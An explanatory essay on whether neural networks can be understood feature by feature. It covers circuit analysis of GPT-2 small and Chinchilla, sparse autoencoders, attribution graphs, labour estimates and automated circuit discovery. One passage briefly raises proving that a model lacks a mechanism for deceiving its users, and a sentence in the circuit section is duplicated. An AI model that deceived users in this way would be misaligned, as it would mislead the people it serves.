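# Can neural networks be understood feature by feature? The scaling limits of manual circuit analysis and the alternatives

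## Features, circuits and the question of scale

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computation. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers can't read the network's methods directly from these numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals.

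In the field's early years, researchers did all three steps largely by hand. They disagree about whether this manual approach can ever cover a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector after layer $\ell$ is therefore a plain sum:

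$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector the token starts with, and the other terms are what the two kinds of component in each layer add. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this view central because it lets a researcher credit each component with its own share of the result. The model converts the last vector into a score, the logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

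Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point, called its attention pattern, and copies in transformed information from the positions with high weight. In "The cat slept because it was tired", a head might attend from "it" to "cat" and add information about the cat to the vector at "it". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They often transform information already present or supply stored facts. At the end of "the Eiffel Tower", for example, an MLP layer might add a representation of Paris. The individual units in an MLP layer are called neurons, and the values of neurons or vectors on a given input are called activations.

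### Features and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to understand a network by the obvious method of explaining its neurons one at a time. Attention heads are also polysemantic, as Sharkey and colleagues note, and whole layers seem too coarse a unit.

Researchers therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Suppose a direction $\phi$ represents "this text is in French". The dot product $\phi \cdot h$ then measures how strongly the activation $h$ represents that property, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the model towards French. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it predicts the property and intervening on it changes the model's behaviour. They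 treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation, since some representations are not single directions.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When feature A alone is active at strength 1, a readout along B or C gives −0.5, and a neuron that sets negative values to zero removes the error. When A and B are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only if features are rarely active together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

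A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a separate network, which researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i, \quad \text{with nearly all } \alpha_i = 0$$

A sparse autoencoder might break down the activation at the word "Paris" in a news story into a large amount of a "French city" feature and a smaller amount of a "news report" feature. The labels come afterwards, from inspecting the texts on which each feature is active. By mid-2024 researchers had run sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters, though many of the extracted features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

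### Circuits and patching

A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. One small circuit consists of two attention heads. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, the pair raises the probability of "Potter". A previous token head records at the earlier "Potter" that the preceding token was "Harry". An induction head at the second "Harry" uses this record to find the earlier "Potter" and copies that token.

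Researchers test such an explanation with activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run to see how the model's answer changes. For example, they might run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copy the output of one attention head from the Italian run into the French run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that head's output carries information about the country that the answer depends on. If the answer doesn't move, the information may travel by another route, or another component may have compensated for the change. Knockout is a cruder method that removes the information without substituting any other, by replacing an activation with zero or with its average over many inputs.

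### A hand analysis from 2022

GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end.

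Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main score was the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object (the right name) minus the logit of the subject (the wrong one). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the model gave the right name a higher probability 99.3% of the time. A person could find the right name by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one left over. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the heads of GPT-2 small do something similar, and which ones.

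Patching needs a second set of inputs without the answer. The researchers used the same templates with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar the same but meant that no name repeated. Then they worked backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen connections. This separates a head's direct effect on a target from its effects through other heads.

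Only a few heads affected the logits directly. Patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 cut the logit difference sharply. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These heads therefore copy whatever name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues called them Name Mover Heads. Two other heads, the Negative Name Mover Heads, lower the logit of the name they attend to. They speculated that this limits how heavily the model is penalized for wrong predictions.

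To find out why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", Wang and colleagues patched the inputs that steer their attention and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When these four heads were patched, the Name Movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues named the four S-Inhibition Heads, with S for subject. These heads attend to the second "John" and pass on two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. The position signal has the greater effect.

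The S-Inhibition Heads do not attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from elsewhere. Earlier in the circuit, the researchers found Duplicate Token Heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads, which locate the same position with the help of Previous Token Heads. Altering only the position information in the output of these earlier heads produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Altering the name while keeping the position produced less than 8%. This part of the circuit evidently works with pointers, passing along a token's position rather than its identity.

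The researchers knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once to check that they had missed none. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the same function. The researchers named the eight most influential of these the Backup Name Mover Heads, which brought the circuit to 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to such losses, but did not test this.

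### How well the circuit held up

Wang and colleagues set three standards for their explanation. One is faithfulness, meaning that the circuit can do the task alone. With all the other heads knocked out, the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference.

Completeness is harder to establish than faithfulness. If a model runs two identical mechanisms in parallel, and either is enough for the task, an account of only one would be faithful but would leave out half of what is there. The completeness test therefore removes the same subset of heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checks that the two still perform alike. This should hold for every subset, but there are far too many to test. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps in performance. A greedy search, which picked heads one by one to make the gap as wide as possible, found subsets with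 a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original 3.56. Either the account was missing some of the machinery for the task, or some of the machinery behaved differently from the description once other parts were removed.

The remaining standard, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to be needed. All of them passed, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the logit difference. A stripped-down circuit with no backup or negative heads scored about as well on faithfulness as the full one, so a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

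It scored about as well on faithfulness as the full one, so a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict the model's mistakes. If the model relies on spotting duplicates, a sentence that repeats "Mary" as well as "John" should confuse it. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of such sentences, up from 0.7%. When the extra mention was of "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.

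"Interpretability in the Wild" did not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do, or how induction heads, previously known for predicting repeated tokens, come to supply a position. It also did not analyze the MLP layers, although knocking out all of them after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task. A preliminary look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, again found a small set of heads with direct influence on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

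The circuit has since become a standard exercise. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test case, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads but credits the discovery to the wrong organisation. But the circuit is a sobering measure of what hand analysis can deliver, because a team of specialists produced an incomplete account of one sentence pattern in a model that was small even by the standards of 2022.

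### Three kinds of program

Wang and colleagues named scaling to larger models as a future challenge. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still list it as one of the field's limitations. The relevant computation may be spread across many components. Most methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviour that matters may extend over a long passage.

Thane Ruthenis put the problem in a helpful form in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, a post on the forum LessWrong of 29 December 2022. Imagine that someone hands you the code of a set of unknown programs, and you must work out exactly what each one does. Ruthenis considers three cases:

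- The programs are in a known language such as Python. You read the code, take notes and run pieces of it. This may be slow, but it is straightforward.
- Someone has randomly perturbed machine code until it happened to behave like a useful program. Each program has some structure, and with great labour you can find it, but the next program has a different structure.
- The programs are in a consistent language that nobody knows. You have to decipher the language, and after that you can simply read.

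The cases differ in how much of the work carries over from one program to the next. Suppose reading a program in a language you know takes an amount of work $r$, and deciphering a program from nothing takes a much larger amount $D$. A hundred programs of perturbed machine code then take about $100D$. A hundred programs in the unknown language take about $D + 100r$, if learning the language is as hard as deciphering one perturbed program, which Ruthenis allows it may be. With perturbed code, the findings about one program help little with the next, and only a method for finding structure is worth reusing. This is the argument for general tools that could take any such program and return its parts. With the unknown language, it makes sense to learn the shared rules first, by hand if necessary, and leave the individual programs until later.

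Ruthenis compares interpretability in general to the problem of perturbed machine code, with each network as its own program. He thinks feature-by-feature work on a very capable model is hopeless because there are too many features. He then proposes that the channels through which a network's parts communicate might resemble the unknown language.

Others start from a more optimistic analogy. Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he thinks of the work as recovering source code from a compiled program. Compilers strip out names and comments, but they follow fixed conventions, such as how one function passes values to another, and anyone who has learned those conventions can use them to read the next program. If networks also follow reusable conventions, they are more like the unknown language than the perturbed code. The 2022 circuit gives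 some support to both views, because the induction heads known from earlier work appeared again in GPT-2 small but did a different job there.

Researchers have responded to the problem of scale in four main ways. Some keep features and circuits as the units of explanation and automate the work of finding, describing and testing them. Others build structure-discovery tools, general methods for splitting a network's weights into parts or finding its high-level variables without advance knowledge of what those are. Ruthenis proposes studying interfaces, the channels between a network's specialised modules, and learning the format of the messages they carry. A more pragmatic group gives up on full reverse engineering and uses partial tools good enough for a particular purpose, such as monitoring a model or correcting its behaviour.

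## The case that hand analysis cannot reach frontier models

Ruthenis calls hand analysis of a very capable model "hopeless" because there are "Too many features", but he gives no count. A large count alone would not prove the point, since libraries can catalogue millions of books by handling each one separately. Features work in combination, so a list of them does not explain what a model does, and the possible combinations far outnumber the features. The argument also assumes that each explanation takes skilled people a long time and still leaves part of the behaviour unexplained, and that they have to start again with a new model.

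Since the 2022 study of GPT-2 small, researchers have tried much larger models, and their results put rough numbers on each of these claims.

### Millions of features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. The team's earlier work had used a one-layer transformer, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model. It worked on Sonnet, and the autoencoders learned features for famous people, cities and security flaws in code. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both images and text, although the researchers trained the autoencoders only on text.

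Many entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes on each feature of the largest dictionary, reading some of the texts that activate it and writing a label. Labeling all 34 million features would take 340 million minutes, or about 2,800 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. The features also form about 580 trillion possible pairs. Without the dead features, the totals fall to about 980 person-years and 69 trillion pairs. At one second per pair, checking those pairs would take nearly ten million person-years.

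On average, fewer than 300 features are active on any one token, so nobody would check every possible pair. Three hundred features form only about 45,000 pairs, many of which will have no joint effect. But a different few hundred features are active on the next token, and no one knows in advance which combinations matter.

Ten minutes per feature is a low estimate. Templeton and colleagues tested their labels for four features by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each. A person who spent ten seconds on each rating would need nearly three hours per feature.

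The size of the dictionary is a weaker point in the calculation. The researchers chose it, so 34 million is not a measurement of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has. A larger dictionary may only split one broad feature into several narrow ones. But the count could also easily be too low. These dictionaries cover only the residual stream halfway through the network, and they may leave up to 35% of the variance in the activations there unexplained. A genuine feature would also be counted as "dead" if it responded only to something that appears less than once in ten million tokens.

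Research at OpenAI suggests that the dead entries came from the training method rather than from a shortage of features to find. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They changed the training so that few entries died, even at the largest sizes they tried. They also expect that a dictionary must be very large to recover all the relevant features, because language models learn so many concepts.

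### The long tail

A plain count gives equal weight to every feature. A sensible researcher would start with the features the model uses most, and might hope that a small fraction of them accounts for most of the model's behavior. Whether this is realistic depends on how quickly usage falls from the most used features to the least used.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a model of this fall-off. They wanted to explain why a language model's loss, its average penalty for poor predictions, falls so smoothly as models grow. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. Networks learn the most frequently useful skills first, and a larger network simply gets further down the list. The probability that a prediction uses the $k$-th skill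 is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(a+1)}}{\zeta(a+1)}$$

where $\zeta(a+1)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If each prediction depends on one skill, the share of predictions that depend on a skill beyond the first $n$ is

$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{1}{\zeta(a+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(a+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-a}}{a\,\zeta(a+1)}$$

Michaud and colleagues use $n$ for the number of skills a network has learned. The same sum applies if $n$ is instead the number of skills researchers have explained, starting with the most used. With $a = 0.5$, explaining 100 skills leaves 7.7% of predictions unexplained, and explaining 10,000 leaves 0.77%. In general, cutting the unexplained share by a factor of ten requires explaining $10^{1/a}$ times as many skills.

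Michaud and colleagues measured a much less favourable exponent than 0.5. In Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083 across the six smaller models. The largest model did not fit the curve. If $a$ is 0.083, cutting the unexplained share tenfold takes about a trillion times as many skills, and halving it takes about 4,200 times as many.

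The trillion should not be taken literally, because the formula assumes an endless list of skills and a real network has learned a finite number. When usage falls this slowly, the formula gives more than a fifth of the total weight to skills after the 34 millionth. If the list stops at 34 million skills, again as an illustration, the most used million account for about 90% of all uses, and reaching 99% takes about 23 million. At ten minutes per skill, the first 90% would take roughly 80 person-years and the next nine percentage points another 1,800. Covering the rarely used skills would therefore still take a huge amount of work, but analysing most of the everyday behaviour looks almost feasible.

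It is unclear how far to trust this theory. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task where it works, made up of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Small networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. To check the theory more directly on real language, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network, judging by how each token would change the weights in training. The theory implies that group sizes should fall with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Even if the uncertainty is only 0.2, $a$ could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, and at 0.44 a tenfold cut takes only about 190 times as many skills.

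For most tokens, loss also improved at several model sizes, whereas the simple version of the theory predicts a single drop. On this theory, that means most tokens depend on several skills, which makes partial coverage a bigger problem. If researchers have explained 90% of the skills in use and a token needs five of them, chosen independently, they can fully account for the token only 59% of the time. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. The theory makes a long tail of skills plausible, but it doesn't establish how long the tail is in a frontier model. It is also encouraging for hand analysis in one respect, because if it is right, understanding a network amounts to working through a list.

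### One behaviour in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tested whether the methods of the GPT-2 small study would work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads.

They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in many subjects. Small models cannot do this. The 70-billion-parameter version gave the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The researchers examined only how Chinchilla gets from an answer to the matching letter, not how it determines the answer.

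The search found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) that, averaged over 128 questions, supplied 80% of the total direct push towards the correct letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into another with a different correct letter, they recovered most of the model's performance. The most interesting heads, which they named Correct Letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter beside the correct answer and copy it.

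Working out what information these heads use was harder. An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at that earlier position, the key. Lieberum and colleagues found they could compress the queries and keys of the Correct Letter heads to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that the three dimensions represented something like "the Nth item in a list". If so, the explanation should still work when the questions look different.

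Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the introductory sentence made no real difference. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version of the heads recovered only between a third and a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. So the heads represent position in a list in a way that is partly general and partly specific to the letters A to D. The researchers described the heads in short pseudocode but warned that its variable names were only approximately right.

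Much remained unexplained even within this narrow question. The two components with the strongest direct effect had a much smaller effect overall, and the team could not determine why. They treated each MLP layer as a single block and did not find most of the circuit that feeds the Correct Letter heads. They called the manual work "very labor intensive" and urged others to automate as much of it as possible.

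The study therefore gives a mixed answer to the question in its title. Finding the components that matter was about as feasible in Chinchilla as in GPT-2 small, but describing what they compute, precisely enough to predict their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, was not feasible with the same tools. This difficulty has little to do with the number of features in the model.

### Interactions between features

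The biggest advance in tracing interactions since 2022 has been the attribution graph, which maps the features that contributed to one output token and their effects on one another. Anthropic published two companion papers on it in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both papers call Haiku a frontier model, though it was the lightweight model in Anthropic's range.

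The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce what the MLP layers output, using features that are rarely active, and each feature can contribute to all later MLP layers. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which researchers can read more easily than the original. For a particular prompt, they then hold the attention patterns and the rescaling steps fixed at the values from the original run. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product,

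$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target feature $t$. Adding up the incoming effects gives the input to the target feature exactly.

For example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

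This is a much richer result than a list of attention heads, and the same method works on any prompt, but the number of interactions becomes a practical problem. Only about a hundred features are active at each token position, yet the edges between them can number in the millions even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, and their usual settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose 20% of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. At one second per edge, reading 20,000 of them would take five and a half hours. Researchers instead follow the main paths and group similar features by hand, so the simple diagram for Dallas depends on a lot of personal judgement.

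Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the mechanism is missing because the replacement model does not copy the original exactly. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. The replacement chose the same next token half the time. To make a graph match the original model on a given prompt, the method adds error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so a path cannot be traced through them.

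The method also doesn't fully explain attention. It holds the attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In one test, the 18-layer model had to complete an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" from a prompt that already supplied the N. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered mainly by affecting where the model attended. The 2022 study of GPT-2 small was largely about why heads attend where they do, so the newer method explains less about attention than the older one.

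### Behaviour spread over many tokens

Each attribution graph explains one token. The best evidence so far that researchers can trace behaviour over a longer stretch of text comes from rhyming couplets. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It had evidently picked out candidate rhymes before starting the second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and changing them there changed the word at the end. The same change at any other token had no effect.

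The researchers did trace the model's planning across several words. But that is a short gap, they could use the rhyme to decide where to look, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

A long answer is much harder, because a full account of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 graphs, plus some explanation of how the earlier words steer the later ones. No published method does this for a frontier model. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they work may widen as models grow, leaving reasoning that "we cannot yet trace". The tools have improved a great deal since 2022, when researchers usually couldn't interpret an MLP layer and GPT-2 small was a serious challenge. But models have also improved, and it isn't obvious that interpretability is catching up.

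### How complete an explanation has to be

Partial explanations may be good enough for many purposes, in which case the long tail matters less. In the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, researchers disagree about whether partial explanations are enough.

They measure completeness by replacing a component with something that does only what the explanation describes and checking how much of the model's performance survives. Zero is the performance when the component always gives its average output, and 100% is the performance of the original model. One of the best results the participants could point to was for an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying by lowering the probability of words the model would otherwise repeat from earlier in the text. The general description explained 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, but a more specific account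 of how the head chooses where to attend explained only 30–40%. One participant guessed that the textbook description of induction heads, the best-known circuit in the field, might explain 10–20%.

The sceptical side of the dialogue argues that such figures are much too low. On the same scale, GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's score, because so much of predicting text is basic grammar and common phrases. An explanation of GPT-4 that scored 90% might therefore cover only what a harmless 2019 model could also do. One participant estimated that an explanation would have to score roughly 98% to keep GPT-4 above the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but said the numbers needed checking.

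One reply is that averages can hide the few crucial places where a better model may differ most from a worse one, and a researcher could study those places directly without explaining everything else. Substitution may also understate an explanation's quality, because replacing a component disturbs the rest of the network in ways unrelated to the explanation.

The reply seems right for someone who wants to know how a model does a particular thing, but it doesn't help someone who wants to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, because the mechanism could be in the unexplained part. The participant who defended partial explanations accepted this, and suggested that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing all features would need an explanation that is something like 99.9% complete.

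### Starting again with each model

The total labor also depends on how much of the work carries over from one model to the next. At ten minutes per feature, a thousand people could label the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary in just under three years. Anthropic released that model in March 2024 and had released Claude 3.5 Haiku by October, and its researchers trained an entirely new set of features for the newer model.

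Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features if their training starts from different random numbers. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failures. For circuits, Lieberum and colleagues left open whether another model would use the same algorithm as Chinchilla to answer multiple-choice questions.

Some knowledge does transfer between models. Heads that behave like induction heads appear in models with up to 13 billion parameters, so researchers know to look for them in a new model. Michaud and colleagues write that this kind of recurrence would make them more optimistic about understanding large models, as would finding that only a few parts of a model matter for any one input. If 90% of the labels carried over from one model to the next, the 2,800 person-years would fall to 280. Nobody has shown transfer on nearly that scale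 between frontier models, so the claim that too little transfers is the least settled part of the argument. It could be badly wrong if networks share more structure than current tools can detect.

### What the argument rules out

The argument shows that people cannot produce a complete account of a frontier model by hand. Its estimates are uncertain, because the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary and the exponent for the tail could be off by a factor of several. But even if the estimates were ten times more favourable, labelling the features in one layer of one model would still take about 280 person-years, not counting the work of analysing their interactions.

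Hand analysis of a large model can still be useful. Without a complete catalogue, the Chinchilla study identified the heads that pick out the right letter, and the Dallas experiment changed an answer in the predicted way. Labelling 300 features active on one token takes 50 hours at ten minutes each, and the labels can be reused wherever the same features appear. A small team can do work on this scale if it has access to the model and a trained dictionary.

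Researchers cannot yet freely choose which behaviours to explain. Lindsey and colleagues gained no satisfying insight from three-quarters of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. A safety team that needs to understand a specific behaviour of a specific model may find that the tools do not adequately explain it.

The labour estimates also depend on people doing all the reading. Templeton and colleagues had already used Claude 3 Opus for some of it in 2024, and if a machine can label a feature for a fraction of a cent, the 2,800 person-years are no longer the obstacle.

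## The case for keeping features and automating the labour

Machines can already label features at about that price. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, estimates that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 costs $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. At the two lower rates, labelling all 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost between $29,000 and $190,000, instead of taking 2,800 years of human work.

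Supporters of the bottom-up view think that features and circuits are the right units, and that manual analysis falls short only because people are slow. They also expect that a correct set of small units would reveal a network's larger structure, so nobody would have to read the units one at a time. These two beliefs don't always go together. Chris Olah, whose work on vision models helped start the field, described the hope for larger structure but would rather have people keep doing the analysis.

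### Larger structure from small units

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, works up from small circuits because a researcher who looks for a particular concept in a network will easily find evidence of it, even in the wrong place. For example, in a vision model with a dog-head detector, the layer before the detector already has features for snouts, fur and eyes. A simple classifier trained on those features can predict dog heads very accurately, so the researcher would report a dog-head feature one layer too early. Claims about small circuits are safer because researchers can check them almost as they would check mathematics.

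Olah hopes to find abstractions above the level of individual features, much as programmers rarely think in machine instructions but can translate down to them when in doubt. He also argues that a very large number of features can still be understandable, because features often come in families whose members differ only in some variable. In vision models, families vary by orientation, scale or hue, and the circuits that compute their members follow the same pattern. A large database is understandable for a similar reason, since its many entries follow a scheme. In some language models, researchers found neurons that each respond to one token in one language. With 10,000 words and 50 languages, such a family could have 500,000 members, but two variables and one rule would describe it.

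Some evidence also suggests that related features are grouped together. In vision networks built with parallel branches, similar features gather in the same branch during training. A small experiment found signs of the same grouping in a network without branches, but the pattern broke down in later layers, probably because of superposition.

Olah concedes that superposition has made such structure much harder to find in language models, which is why most of his examples come from vision. He expects the structure to appear once researchers can undo superposition, but calls the whole essay extremely speculative. Sparse autoencoders have since made his expectation easier to test, but it remains an expectation, based largely on vision models.

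### Automated circuit discovery

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that people who find circuits by hand mostly follow the same routine. They choose a behaviour and a way to score it, decide which units to study, and then patch activations until only the necessary connections remain. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching, which takes most of the time, with an algorithm called ACDC.

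ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges on this description. The algorithm then goes through them:

1. Run the model on prompts that show the behaviour and on corrupted prompts that don't, and store the activations from the corrupted prompts.
2. Starting at the output, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the corrupted value.
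3. Measure how much further the predictions have moved from the original model's. If the change is below a threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the other edges, working back towards the input.

In symbols, ACDC deletes edge $e$ if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the part of the graph still in place, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The quantity $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they diverge.

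One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's edges, about 0.2%. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in their circuit.

The algorithm was less reliable elsewhere. On the indirect object task, it missed the Negative Name Mover Heads unless the threshold was very low, because these heads work against the right answer. Results also depended heavily on which activations were patched in. In two tiny models whose algorithms were known in advance, ACDC did badly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros. A researcher studying an unknown circuit would have no known answer to compare the results with, to see which setting was right.

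ACDC is also slow on large models, since every edge needs its own run. Testing 32,000 edges on 128 prompts takes about 4.1 million runs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

Here $L$ is the score for the behaviour, and $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are an edge's values on the normal and corrupted prompts. The gradient $\partial L / \partial e$ is the rate at which the score changes for small changes in the edge's value, and multiplying it by the change in value from patching estimates the effect on the score. One backward pass, the calculation that supplies gradients during training, gives the gradient for every edge. Each prompt needs one backward pass and two forward passes, so 128 prompts take 384 passes.

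In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) ranked all the edges by the estimate and kept the highest. The resulting circuits matched hand-made ones better than ACDC's did on two of three tasks. This is surprising because, in a small model, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. A gradient gives the initial rate of change, so it misleads when the effect later levels off. Evidently a rough ranking was enough to pick out many of the right edges. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimate to discard most of the graph and ACDC to examine the rest.

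Both studies tested their methods against human-made circuits, which both teams admit contain mistakes. Neither method explains what the surviving components do.

### Explain, simulate, score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the work of describing what neurons respond to. GPT-4 reads passages of text with a neuron's activation at each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. In a step called simulation, a model then reads only the description and some text, and predicts the activation at each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

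Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 8, 0, 0 and 10 on the words "The Seine flows through Paris". The description "French places" might lead to predictions of 0, 9, 0, 0 and 9, which score 0.99. The description "capital cities" might lead to predictions of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. These miss the activation on "Seine" but still score 0.72, so a description can score fairly high despite a real error.

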